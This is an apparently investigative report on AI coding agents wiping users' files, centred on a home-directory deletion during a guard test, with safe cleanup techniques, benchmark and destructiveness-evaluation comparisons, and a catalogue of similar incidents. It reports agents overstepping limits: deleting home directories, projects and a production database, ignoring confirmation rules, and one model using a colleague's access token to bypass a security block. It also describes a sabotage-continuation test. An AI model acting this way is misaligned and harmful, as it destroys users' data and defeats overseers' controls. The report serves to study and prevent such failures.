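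The most important change is that a folder called `outside` replaces the home directory, so if the guard fails, the test deletes only an empty folder. This is possible because the guard receives the allowed folder as an argument. If /tmp were written into the guard itself, a test would need a target outside /tmp, and the home directory is the obvious choice. The new version also tests a link that leads out of the allowed folder, which is the problem Opus 4.8 had set out to solve and one the home directory would have tested poorly.

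Running the test in a container would protect against mistakes in the test code too. A container has its own file system, so even a command to delete everything would not reach the user's files unless someone had mounted them inside. The day after Guillemot's thread, Willison recommended running unattended agents in a container or virtual machine with no access to home directories.

Each path in the new version has its own variable, and `readonly` prevents any later line from changing `scratch`. Variables that other programs rely on need extra care. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in July by Willison (2026), said that file deletions by GPT-5.6 most often happened when the model tried to point HOME to a temporary folder and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. TMPDIR, which sets where programs put temporary files, carries a similar risk. *Possible stale Cursor sandbox state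 after CLI exit contributed to deletion*, a report by a user of the coding tool Cursor, describes an agent that stored the path of its test folder in TMPDIR and then deleted the folder, while later commands kept trying to create files there.

The check before the final deletion catches empty and unexpected paths. If `dir` is empty, `rm -rf "$dir"/*` becomes a command to delete everything in the root folder, and `cd $dir; rm -rf *` runs the deletion in the home directory, because `cd` without a destination goes there. Writing `${dir:?}` instead of `$dir` makes the script stop with an error if the variable is empty. In Guillemot's case, the variable held a valid path to the wrong folder, so only a comparison with the expected path would have caught the error.

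A dry run, which prints each deletion without carrying it out, would also have revealed the problem. Anyone who reads the last line of the faulty test's output, including the agent, can see the problem. Zhong, Liao and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that today's agents have limited information about what their file operations do.

The test could have checked whether the guard worked without deleting anything, because a guard's decision can be separate from the deletion. cc-safe-setup, a set of add-on checks for Claude Code, is tested this way. According to its *Prevent Claude Code rm -rf Disasters*, a verification command sends each check a sample such as `rm -rf /` and reads whether the answer is "blocked" or "allowed", so a wrong answer deletes nothing. *An AI Agent Issued rm -rf / to Test Its Own Safety Limits* describes an agent that instead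 tested a filter by issuing the actual command, which the filter blocked.

The deletion is still worth testing separately, because a script can fail to act on its guard's correct result. That test can run on the scratch folder.

### Why rm did not refuse

As a safeguard, the Linux version of the rm command won't delete the root folder, /, unless the user adds the option `--no-preserve-root`. It checks the folder's identity on the disk, so writing the path another way doesn't bypass the safeguard. The macOS version won't delete the root folder either.

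Neither version protects home directories. Willison (2025) quoted a case in which Claude Code ran a deletion command with ~/ at the end, and rm carried it out. Such a command can be legitimate, because an administrator who removes a user's account may want to delete the home directory too. Hardly anyone ever has a good reason to delete the root folder. Even so, the root folder's protection doesn't cover `rm -rf /*`, because the shell replaces the asterisk with the names of the folders inside the root, and rm receives a list that doesn't include the root itself.

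File permissions didn't protect the files either. On a typical Linux system, an ordinary user can't remove the folder /home/dev, because that requires permission to change /home. But the user can delete everything inside it, so rm would empty the folder and then report an error about the folder itself.

### Why /tmp survived

The simplest explanation is that nothing tried to delete /tmp. It lies outside the home directory, so a clean-up step that ran rm -rf on HOME would not have touched it. According to 机器之心, the test did include /tmp as a target, but only to check that the guard blocked its deletion. That check makes sense even for a script that cleans /tmp, since the script should delete the agents' folders but keep the shared folder that contains them. Guillemot's remark that the script could not delete /tmp would then be true, but it would describe the guard working correctly.

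The survival of the session logs is harder to explain, but it may be due to the exact form of the command. If the clean-up ran `rm -rf "$target"/*`, the asterisk would have skipped every hidden folder, including Claude Code's own, which is ~/.claude according to Anthropic's *Explorez le répertoire .claude*. But login keys and many settings would have survived too, and Guillemot wrote that only /tmp and the logs were left. Unless he was exaggerating, that counts against this explanation.

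### Tools that already clean /tmp

Guillemot's original problem was common. cc-safe-setup's guide *Prevent Claude Code Temp File Accumulation* cites a user who found 823 Claude Code files in /tmp, which it says took up 1.2 GB. It warns that a full /tmp can also leave the settings file empty the next time Claude Code writes to it.

Fable pointed out that the difficulty is avoiding deleting files that an agent still needs. Unix-like systems solve part of this by letting a program keep using a deleted file that it already has open. The system frees the space only after the program closes the file. But an agent waiting in a terminal may expect to find its temporary files by name a week later, even if it has none of them open. Checking for open files would miss some of the files it needs.

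Many Linux systems already delete old temporary files. In *Went through the tmp dir of a server, found odd stuff*, an undated discussion on the Linux Foundation's forum, one participant says that Ubuntu empties /tmp at each restart, Fedora keeps it in memory, and Red Hat's systems remove files nobody has used for ten days. Details have changed since, and the usual tool for deleting files by age is now systemd-tmpfiles, part of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux distributions.

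By default, systemd-tmpfiles runs once a day. Where the distribution has kept the standard settings, it removes files from /tmp if no program has read them, written to them or changed their properties for ten days. It removes old links without following them, so deleting a link does not delete what it points to. Under these settings, an agent could sit idle for a week without losing its files, but might lose them after two weeks. Ten days of leftover files from many agents might still fill Guillemot's disk. He could have set a shorter limit, but the tool would then have wrongly deleted more files.

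Locking each agent's folder solves the problem of idle agents. systemd-tmpfiles skips any folder on which a program holds a file lock, along with everything inside it. The standard command `flock` can lock an agent's folder and then start the agent, so one line could have replaced Fable's detection script. The operating system releases the lock when the agent and any helper programs that inherited it have exited, even after a crash.

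A private temporary folder comes closest to what Guillemot asked for. The systemd setting `PrivateTmp` gives a service its own empty /tmp, which other programs don't share, and systemd deletes the contents when the service stops. The command `systemd-run` can start an agent as such a service. Because systemd tracks the processes it starts, it can detect whether the agent is still running, and it keeps the agent's files until the agent exits, even if that takes a week. However, agents can no longer exchange files through /tmp, and the space isn't freed if an agent never exits.

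On a system without systemd, such as macOS, a short start-up script can do something similar. It creates a folder with `mktemp -d`, sets TMPDIR to that folder, starts the agent, waits for it to exit and deletes the folder. The script misses files from any program that ignores TMPDIR and writes to /tmp directly. Claude Code itself did so in March 2026, when YoshKoz (2026) reported on GitHub that every shell command it ran left a small file in /tmp, and that some users collected more than 174 of them in 12 hours.

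YoshKoz proposed an add-on that deletes these files at the end of a session. It deletes only files that match one name pattern and belong to the current user, so it should not affect a home directory. But the pattern matches files from all of that user's sessions, so when one agent finishes, the add-on also deletes the files of agents that are still running. The loss is probably minor, because each file only records the current folder after a command. Deleting files across all sessions would be a serious mistake with the larger files Guillemot wanted to remove.

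Size limits cap the space temporary files can use without deleting any of them. Linux can keep /tmp in memory as a tmpfs, a file system with a maximum size, which is half of the machine's memory by default. Files in use are safe from deletion until the machine restarts, and runaway temporary files can't fill the rest of the disk. But once the space runs out, every program that tries to write there gets an error, including agents in the middle of a task. A limit for each agent's folder is fairer than one for all of /tmp, since an agent that fills its own share doesn't stop the others. Container software such as Docker can set this limit when it starts the agent.

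Someone who still prefers to clean up by hand can make mistakes reversible. Lancetta, a Mac program developed by Fazioli, lists folders that agents have left behind and moves them to the Trash after the user has seen the list (Fazioli, 2026, *Lancetta how-to #6*). The user can restore the files until the Trash is emptied, though they take up space until then.

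## Whether the change of model caused the loss

Tom's Hardware suggested in its headline that the switch to Opus 4.8 "may have contributed" to the loss. It almost certainly did in the sense that Fable 5 would have written different code if it had stayed in the session, and this particular accident would probably not have happened. But a second run of Opus 4.8 would probably have avoided the accident too, because a language model's output is partly random and the same request rarely produces the same script twice.

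The claim matters only if the switch made this kind of loss more likely, for example because Fable 5 would usually have noticed the reused variable. The switch could have raised the risk in three ways: Opus 4.8 may write more faulty code than Fable 5, it may be more likely to take destructive actions, or changing models mid-task may cause mistakes whichever models are involved.

If the press account of the bug is right, the deletion required both bad code (the reused variable) and bad judgement (the choice of the real home directory as a target). One model can be better than another at programming but worse at judging risk, so each ability needs separate evidence.

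### Coding scores

Fable 5 is clearly better at programming than Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software problems that engineers have checked are solvable | 95% | 88.6% |
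| SWE-bench Pro | Harder problems that need larger changes across several files | 80% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 tasks carried out by typing commands | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| FrontierCode, Main subset | Changes to open-source projects, checked mostly with hidden tests | 48.8% | 37.3% |
| FrontierCode, Diamond subset | The same kind of task, with lower scores for every model | 30.2% | 14.5% |

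Opus 4.8 failed about one and a half times as often as Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro, and more than twice as often on SWE-bench Verified. Fable 5 also did better on FrontierSWE, a set of 17 long projects with a limit of 20 hours each. The gap was smallest on Terminal-Bench, the closest of these to writing and running a clean-up script. However, Fable's classifiers sent about a fifth of its attempts there to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same model without those classifiers, scored 88%.

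None of these benchmarks counts mistakes like the one that emptied Guillemot's home directory. They mostly grade the finished work, so a throwaway test script the model writes along the way affects the score only if it spoils the result. The agents also work in isolated environments, where an agent that wiped its home directory would fail the task and get the same score as one that gave an ordinary wrong answer.

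The benchmark tasks are also hard, while a model can mistakenly reuse a variable in a short script even when the work is well within its ability. A model that solves more hard problems probably makes fewer such slips, but the scores don't measure how many fewer.

Opus 4.8 can notice small flaws in code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model describes a test in which Claude analyses data with a small program. A few data points are bad, and the program may handle them badly, for instance by counting a broken measurement as zero. Claude should notice this and fix it before reporting a result. Opus 4.8 was the first model that never reported a false number in this test. Models that failed usually noticed the questionable logic but reported the number anyway.

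Anthropic calls this a toy test and warns that it predicts little about long sessions, where Claude is most likely to make such mistakes. Guillemot's session already had a lot of history when Opus 4.8 wrote its delete script, and Fable 5 would have had most of that history to work with too.

Better programmers than Opus 4.8 have also made this kind of mistake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, Opus 5 mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it. Fable 5 would probably have been less likely than Opus 4.8 to reuse the variable, but that does not establish that Fable would have caught the error.

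### Tests of destructive actions

The best evidence on judging risk favours Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested how readily its models take destructive actions in Claude Code for the June system card, and Mythos 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's researchers searched the company's own Claude Code sessions for cases where a Claude model had taken a destructive action without adequate permission or against an explicit instruction. These actions included deleting files, altering a live database and bypassing the automatic checks that run when a programmer saves changes to a project. The researchers cut each session off just before the destructive step and had several models continue it for up to eight actions each. In preliminary experiments, the first destructive command came after the eighth action in fewer than 2% of runs. Opus 4.7 then rated the commands in each continuation from 0 to 10 on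 several measures, without access to the accompanying reasoning or comments.

Mythos 5 acted destructively more often than Opus 4.8, and its destructive actions had a wider impact, such as changes to shared databases rather than local code. It also bypassed safeguards and went beyond the user's request more often. All these differences were statistically significant, and Anthropic called the result an apparent regression. The finding is easier to believe because companies have little reason to invent bad news about a model on the day they release it. Fable 5 has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as Mythos 5, so it should act the same way unless a classifier intervenes.

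In one example of this overeagerness, from a separate audit, Mythos 5 had to submit a code change, but the tool it needed was blocked "due to security concerns". It then came across another employee's access token and used it, after writing in its reasoning that doing so was "ethically questionable".

The destructiveness test used sessions that had already gone wrong, so its scores are much worse than in ordinary use. Anthropic flags only 1–2% of sessions as destructive.

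The test is also limited because the models did not work on a real computer. They could read the real files, but Opus 4.7 made up the result of every other command, guided by a long description of the environment. A reused variable does damage only when a script actually runs. If Opus 4.7 overlooked the bug while simulating the computer, it would have reported a successful test, and the files would have seemed intact. The results are therefore better evidence about deletions a model chooses to make than about accidental ones, which makes them much more relevant to the decision to aim a test at the home directory than to the bug.

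Broader tests show a smaller difference between the two models. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8 in alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what the company intends. That rating covers deception, cooperation with misuse and many other behaviours, not only the treatment of files. But Anthropic also warned that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity suggested that the model represents these actions as transgressive while taking them.

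In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 took far fewer reckless and destructive actions than the two Opus models before it, but that milder cases still occurred inside the company. People who tried the model before its release complained that it deleted files when this was "only debatably necessary for the task", and that it stopped too often to ask unnecessary questions. In Guillemot's case, it apparently did not ask whether it could use his home directory.

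Opus 5, which ran between the two switches, may have been the safest of the three. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes an audit in which an investigator model put each Claude model through about 1,600 scenarios, twice each. Some continued real sessions in which a model had acted destructively. The audit measured reckless tool use, which Anthropic defines as consequential actions that go beyond the request and could be hard to reverse. Opus 5 did significantly less of this than earlier models. But it ignored explicit limits about as often as Opus 4.8 and slightly more often than Mythos 5. In one case, Opus 5 received a reminder that any deletion needed the user's confirmation in the current turn, but it treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as enough and deleted 120 jobs.

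Opus 5 is also much better at coding than Opus 4.8. On these results, the switch from Fable 5 to Opus 5 should have made a reckless action less likely, and the switch from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 may have undone some of that benefit. If a downgrade contributed to the loss, the second switch is therefore the more plausible cause.

OpenAI's results also suggest that newer models aren't always more careful. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI grades misbehaviour by severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking or disabling a monitoring system. In simulations of the model's deployment, GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions slightly more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. In one simulation, a user had authorised it to delete three particular virtual machines (simulated computers that run on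 a server). GPT-5.6 could not find them, so it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed their working copies of the code.

### Handing over in the middle of a task

A change of model could cause a mistake even if both models were equally good. The new model can read the conversation and the files, but it may not have the old model's private reasoning. Suppose Fable had started a test and planned to delete the test's temporary folder at the end. Opus 4.8, unaware of that plan, could then have reused the variable that held the folder's path.

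According to Guillemot, however, Opus 4.8 wrote both the delete script and the test after the second switch. If so, it created the variable, reused it and ran the clean-up itself, without a plan inherited from Fable. The handover could explain the loss only if Fable or Opus 5 had already written part of the test, and the session logs would show whether either had.

A handover can also help, because the new model reads the work without being committed to the design. A second reader is useful in human teams for much the same reason. Guillemot credited Opus 4.8 with noticing the danger from symbolic links, though Fable's own review might have found it a few minutes later.

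Terminal-Bench offers some evidence, because Fable's results there include many handovers. Anthropic reports that 20.9% of Fable's attempts triggered a classifier, after which Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task. Mythos 5 scored 88% without any switches, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% when it worked alone from the start. If the flagged tasks were typical, and Opus 4.8 did as well when it took over as when it started from scratch, Fable's score should have been a weighted average of the two:

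0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 ≈ 86.9

Fable actually scored 84.3%, which is 2.6 points less than calculated. If the whole shortfall came from the attempts that changed models, their success rate was about 12 points lower than assumed. The handover between models could have caused this difference.

The shortfall has two other good explanations. The classifiers are meant to detect security work, where Mythos 5 is far ahead of Opus 4.8, so they may have flagged the tasks on which Opus 4.8 does worst. The shortfall could also easily be chance, since there were only 89 tasks with about five attempts at each. Anthropic could resolve much of this by publishing both models' scores on the flagged tasks alone. Even proof that handovers lower scores would show only that the second model finished fewer tasks, not that it broke more things.

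The destructiveness test is closer to Guillemot's situation because it also required a model to take over mid-session. The sessions came from several versions of Mythos and Opus, so Opus 4.8 often had to continue another model's work. It was still less destructive than Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 was also continuing other models' sessions, so the comparison can't show whether either model would have done better without a handover.

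In earlier experiments of this type, Anthropic found that models were more destructive when they continued their own sessions than when they continued another model's. This does not show that switching models makes an agent safer, because the researchers had picked sessions in which a model had gone wrong. Opus 4.6's sessions, for example, had already brought out its particular weaknesses, so it naturally did badly when it continued them.

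A model might also continue a bad course of action because its predecessor had started it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, added steps to a transcript to make it look as if the model had begun to sabotage AI safety research. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage in 14% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 1%. Sabotage is very different from a careless test, and the institute cautions that models may never encounter such a transcript in real use. Still, the result gives no reason to think that Opus 4.8 is unusually likely to continue bad behavior from a conversation it inherits.

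Anthropic has also tested fallback directly, mainly for misuse. In about 440 investigations of Fable 5 with its classifiers on, over half of the conversations fell back to Opus 4.8. The combination seemed less open to misuse than Opus 4.8 alone. The scores measured cooperation with harmful requests, not whether the combination deletes more files.

Anthropic found that letting Opus 5 fall back to Opus 4.8 made the system slightly less aligned on some measures. It attributed this to Opus 5 being the better-aligned model. Mixing in a less aligned model would have this effect even if the handover itself posed no special danger. Anthropic still believes that Opus 5 is safer overall with fallback than without it, because Opus 4.8 is less capable. This makes sense when the danger is a user who wants to attack someone, but lower capability does little to protect a user's own files, since deleting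 a home directory takes hardly any capability.

### How much blame the downgrade deserves

The downgrade is a weak explanation for the loss. Fable 5 would probably have written a better test, but Anthropic's results suggest that, if anything, it would have been less careful about where it ran that test.

These two effects could cancel out. If, for example, Fable 5 made half as many coding slips as Opus 4.8 but were twice as likely to run a dangerous test on something valuable, the chance of both mistakes together would be about the same for the two models. Nobody has measured either rate for tests of deletion scripts, so the switch may have raised the risk, lowered it or left it roughly unchanged.

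Fable also played a part before the switch, when it started the adversarial review without being asked. Anthropic measured a habit of exceeding requests in Mythos 5, and this looks like a mild case of it. A review is harmless in itself, and many developers would welcome one, but without this one there would probably have been no classifier block, and perhaps no second script to test.

If the classifier had not triggered, Fable would have continued the review. It might well have found the same problem with symbolic links, written a similar guard and decided to test it. It would then have had to choose a target for the test, as Opus 4.8 did, and could have made the same mistake if it had not considered what would happen if the test failed.

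Someone who still blames the downgrade could fairly reply that a better programmer is more likely to think about which folder to test on. A strong engineer tests a dangerous tool on a dummy folder out of both caution and skill. If the same is true of language models, the coding scores are relevant to the choice of target as well as to the bug. The stronger programmer was more destructive in the destructiveness test, which counts against this, but that test had little to do with how models design experiments.

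This single incident can't show whether the change of model caused the loss, because the number of times Opus 4.8 has taken over a session and tested a deletion script without trouble is unknown. The news report would read the same whether such sessions led to an accident one time in a hundred, which would be alarming, or one time in a million. The press is also unlikely to cover a session in which the replacement model caught Fable's mistake.

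### An experiment that would settle it

Experimenters could test this by replaying the session many times with different models. Each run would start from the same point, shortly before the review, with the same conversation, files and settings. It would use a virtual machine with dummy files in the home directory and no access to anything real. The experimenters would restore the machine to its original state after each run. The commands would have to be executed, because a simulated computer might not reproduce the bug.

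| Models in the run | What a comparison with the original sequence would show |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, then Opus 5, then Opus 4.8 | This is the original sequence |
| Fable 5's model throughout, with the classifiers off | The combined effect of the two switches |
| Fable 5, then Opus 5 to the end | The effect of the second switch |
| Opus 4.8 from the first message | The effect of taking over another model's work |

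The last of these is the hardest to interpret, because Opus 4.8 would have its own discussion with the user and might never begin a review. A cleaner test of the handover would replace Opus 4.8 halfway through with a fresh copy of itself and remove the earlier private reasoning. Any increase in mistakes would come from the interruption, since the model would be the same before and after.

The number of runs needed depends on how rare the accident is. If Opus 4.8 deleted the home directory in 10% of runs and Fable 5 in 5%, a standard calculation suggests that about 430 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, it would take about 4,700 runs of each. The experimenters should therefore also count near misses. They could record how often a model uses the real home directory as a target, how often it reuses the variable, and how often it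 notices the problem before running the script. These events should be more common than a deletion, and they would show whether the models differ in coding, in judgement or in both.

Replaying only Guillemot's session would bias the comparison against Opus 4.8, a problem Anthropic also found in its own tests. The session is famous because Opus 4.8 failed in it, and the conversation may contain something that makes that model in particular likely to fail. A fair comparison would add several dozen similar tasks not chosen for their outcome, such as writing a guard for a backup program or a tool that removes old log files.

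Outside researchers could not easily run Fable 5 without a change of model, because its classifiers might stop the review as they did in August. Anthropic could turn the classifiers off, and partners with access to Mythos 5 could use that model instead. But anyone with a Claude subscription and a spare virtual machine could ask Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 to write a safe deletion script and prove that it works, then count how often each model tries the script on the home directory.

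## Other cases in which AI agents deleted users' files

Since late 2025, users of coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the software company Cursor have reported losing home directories, entire drives and family photographs to mistaken delete commands. The cases involve four kinds of error: a wrong path, a redefined HOME variable, a valuable folder mistaken for a disposable one, and a link that redirected the deletion to another location.

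### A wrong path in the command

In December 2025 a Mac user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old code repository. Claude Code ran this command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three paths are ordinary project folders. The last is the user's home directory, and rm deletes every path it receives. In the Reddit post *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, the user reported losing the desktop, the keychain (where macOS stores passwords) and Claude's login details. The post does not name the model.

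It also doesn't explain how `~/` got into the command. The repository may have contained a folder named "~", which programs sometimes create by accident when they use a path like `~/cache` without expanding `~` to the home directory. An agent tidying the repository would see a stray folder and add it to the list. Without quotation marks, the shell reads that name as the home directory.

The case is better documented than most because the command is public, and Willison quoted it at the time. But the command comes from Claude's reading of a log the user had given it. Some readers didn't believe the story. In tamnd's Hacker News discussion, *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, one commenter doubted that anyone able to read an agent's logs would have no backup, and another added that Apple's backup program is trivial to turn on. This is a weak reason for doubt, since Guillemot,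 a chief technology officer, reportedly had no daily backup either.

Windows users have described similar errors that deleted files from much higher in the directory tree. In *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, a user of Cursor's coding tool blamed Opus 4.7 for the deletion. The user suspected faulty quotation marks, because the agent had mixed commands for PowerShell and the older Command Prompt, which handle them differently. If a path containing a space loses its quotation marks, Windows can read it as two paths. A stray backslash would be worse, because a backslash alone means the top of the drive.

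At least two such reports involve Google's coding tool Antigravity. The post *CRITICAL BUG* describes an agent that was supposed to clean up one project subfolder but targeted the top level of the C: drive instead. In Saw_Moe's *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Claude was running inside Antigravity and deleted the whole web application while trying to remove a single conflicting folder. When Claude admitted this, it mentioned a delete command that had been running for more than 16 minutes. The command as Claude quoted it contains no path, so the post doesn't show what went wrong.

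OpenAI's older models also deleted users' files. A user in the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to delete unnecessary files in a project, but it started deleting the C: drive instead. The user noticed only when error messages appeared for files Codex had no permission to delete, and put the loss at 700 GB, the same figure as in Guillemot's case.

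Each of these forum posts is weak evidence, because it comes from one annoyed user and the explanation is usually that user's theory or the agent's. The posts are more convincing together, because people using different products describe much the same failure.

The error in Guillemot's case was harder to spot than the one in December, if the press account of his case is right. A careful reader could have spotted the `~/` at the end of the December command. The final command in Guillemot's case reportedly contained only a variable, so a reader would have had to trace its value back through the script.

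### A redefined HOME variable

On 10 July 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs the AI startup OthersideAI, wrote on X that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model, had accidentally deleted almost all of his Mac's files. The incident became the best-known case of its kind, and the post had 4.5 million views, according to an article listed in the AI Incident Database. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Sol was carrying out a clean-up task in Codex's full-access mode, which runs commands without a sandbox.

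Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, responded on 16 July that the company had investigated "a handful of reports". In the statement Willison quoted, Sottiaux said the deletions were most common in full-access mode without the sandbox or auto-review, a feature in which another model checks risky commands. Sol would try to use HOME for a temporary folder and then delete the real home directory, which he called "an honest mistake".

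Using HOME in this way is a normal testing technique. Many programs look for their settings in the home directory, so a developer can point HOME to an empty folder to see how a program behaves for a new user. The change may not last as long as the agent expects, though. Here `echo` again only prints the delete command, and /home/dev is the real home directory:

```
mkdir /tmp/test-home
HOME=/tmp/test-home ./run-tests.sh   # HOME changes for this program only
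echo rm -rf "$HOME"                  # prints: rm -rf /home/dev
```

An agent that had just set HOME to /tmp/test-home might expect the last line to remove that folder. The same thing can happen when a harness starts a new shell for each command, because the new shell has the original value of HOME. Sottiaux's statement does not specify which happened. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* describes the model as clearing the variable, but that alone would not delete any files.

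According to Vaughan, Codex version 0.144.5, which OpenAI released on the day of Sottiaux's statement, recognised more forms of the rm -rf command and gave clearer reasons when it rejected one. Sottiaux also promised to steer users towards safer permission settings, add safeguards to the harness and update the developer message, which contains OpenAI's standing instructions to the model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* adds that he promised a detailed post-mortem and said such incidents happened "extremely rarely".

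OpenAI had fixed the fault by 20 August, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), which traces the fault to a clean-up routine meant for temporary folders. According to *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, from the news aggregator Daily News, OpenAI told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on dangerous deletions, and trained the model further to avoid destructive behaviour.

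This is the closest match to the bug the press described in Guillemot's case. Both agents were trying to remove a temporary folder and used a variable that pointed to the home directory. But the instruction about system variables would probably not have helped Guillemot, because a script can copy the value of HOME into its own variable, as the press account implies, without changing HOME.

Another Sol case resembles the other half of Guillemot's accident, the choice of something real as a test target. Three days after Shumer's post, the developer Bruno Lemos reported that Sol had deleted the production database his live service depended on. According to Vaughan, Sol had decided by itself to run "destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and they often wipe a database first so that every run starts from the same state, which is harmless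 on a test database. Sottiaux's explanation doesn't cover the Lemos case, since a wrong value of HOME would not normally make a test run on a production database.

### A valuable folder mistaken for a disposable one

In a Reddit post that Tom's Hardware reported on 7 August 2026, a developer described asking Opus 5 for a backup of their system. The agent was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, which writes the folder C:\Users as /c/Users. According to the outlet, Opus 5 was expecting the Windows form, took the other for a backup it had put in the wrong place, and ran this command to remove it:

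```
rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"
```

The command deleted the user's profile folder, the Windows equivalent of a home directory. The developer wrote that it had wiped the "entire drive", although the path covered only that folder. Opus 5 reportedly said "Sorry, typo" afterwards, but it had spelled the path correctly and misunderstood what was in it. This account relies on one anonymous post, which quotes the command.

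Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, made a similar mistake in early 2026 when the developer Nick Davidov asked it to organise his wife's desktop. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC* quotes a screenshot in which Claude admits that its script ran `rm -rf` on "what it thought was a separate empty folder". The folder held 15 years of family photographs, which Davidov later recovered from an earlier iCloud backup point. The article does not specify which Claude model was running.

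The folder names may have caused the confusion. By default, a Mac treats "Photos" and "photos" as the same folder, so an agent that thinks it has created one next to the other has created nothing. This is only a guess, but it would explain how Claude could believe there was a separate folder.

Claude could also have easily tested whether the folder was empty, as it thought, by using rmdir, which deletes a folder only if it is empty and otherwise stops with an error. Its script used rm -rf instead, which skips that check. Many clean-up scripts written by people do the same, because people use rm -rf out of habit.

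An agent can also identify a folder correctly but be wrong about whether anyone still needs it. Vaughan describes a case from April 2026 in which Codex was rewriting a Python project in another programming language, Go. Codex concluded that the rewrite was complete enough to clean up and deleted the entire project. Auto-review approved the command. Vaughan attributes the decision to Sol, but OpenAI did not preview that model until June, so an earlier model was probably responsible. The command was recognizable as a large deletion inside the user's project, but to identify it as a mistake, the reviewing model would have had to judge whether the new program was finished.

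Guillemot's case only partly fits this group. Opus 4.8 treated HOME as valuable, since its test was meant to show that the script would refuse to delete it. According to press reports, the mistake was reusing the variable in the next step.

### Deletion through links

In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The agent had followed junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The developer later deleted the post, according to TechRadar's 25 September article *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

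According to SC Media UK, Claude was repairing software for analysing historical stock-options data and had completed most of its tasks. The accident happened while it was rebuilding a testing environment. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report based on the post, adds that the developer had asked Claude to update a mirror, or copy, of the project. An existing script could not update the mirror in place, so Claude wrote a replacement that first deleted the old copy.

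The old copy contained 614 junctions. The script followed them into the live project and erased files there, instead of deleting the junctions themselves. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions. The developer attributed 7,332 of them to the old copy, which leaves the 48,218 reported in headlines. The script also damaged the project's .git folder, where the version-control program Git keeps the history that could have restored the files, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. The script had already finished by the time Claude told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something.

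The agent made more than 500 deletions a second, so the developer had little chance to intervene. The figures are unusually precise, but they all come from the developer, and Antipov notes that nobody had independently confirmed the scale of the loss. It is not known which model the agent used.

This was essentially the accident Opus 4.8 was trying to prevent on Guillemot's machine, and it shows that the danger was real. A guard that checks only the folder it is given would have allowed the deletion, because the mirror was the right folder to delete. The script needed to detect each junction as it reached it.

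Claude users had reported this failure before. In one case on cc-safe-setup's list of deletion reports, Claude followed a junction inside a project to the user's home directory and deleted everything there.

Redirected folders may have caused a similar loss in Codex. Another user in the thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* had moved folders such as Downloads and Documents to a second drive, while Windows still treated them as part of the user's profile. When the user asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to move some source code to that drive, about 240 GB of other data disappeared. The agent may have misread where the redirected folders were, but an ordinary wrong path could also explain the loss.

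### Agents cleaning up after themselves

In most of these cases, the agent was trying to remove something it had made or believed to be worthless.

| Case | What the agent meant to delete | What it deleted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, December 2025 | Project folders | Most of a Mac's home directory | Reddit post with the command |
| Claude Cowork, early 2026 | An empty folder | 15 years of photographs | Screenshot of Claude's admission |
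| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 (Shumer) | A temporary folder, if OpenAI's general explanation applies | Almost all files on a Mac | Post on X; OpenAI's statement about similar cases |
| Opus 5, August 2026 | A misplaced backup | A Windows profile folder | Reddit post with the command |
| Opus 4.8, August 2026 (Guillemot) | The test's temporary files, according to the press | A home directory | Thread on X with a screenshot |
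| Claude Code, September 2026 | An old copy of a project | The copy and much of the live project | Reddit post, since deleted, with figures from a log |

This pattern is partly trivial, because agents usually run rm -rf to clean up. If they ran it just as often for other purposes, the list might look different.

But a mistake is also more likely to do damage during a clean-up. The agent relies on its beliefs about earlier steps, such as which folder it created, what a variable holds or whether a copy is complete. If one of those beliefs is wrong when the agent writes a file, the file often ends up in the wrong place, where someone can find it later, but a folder deleted because of the same error is gone.

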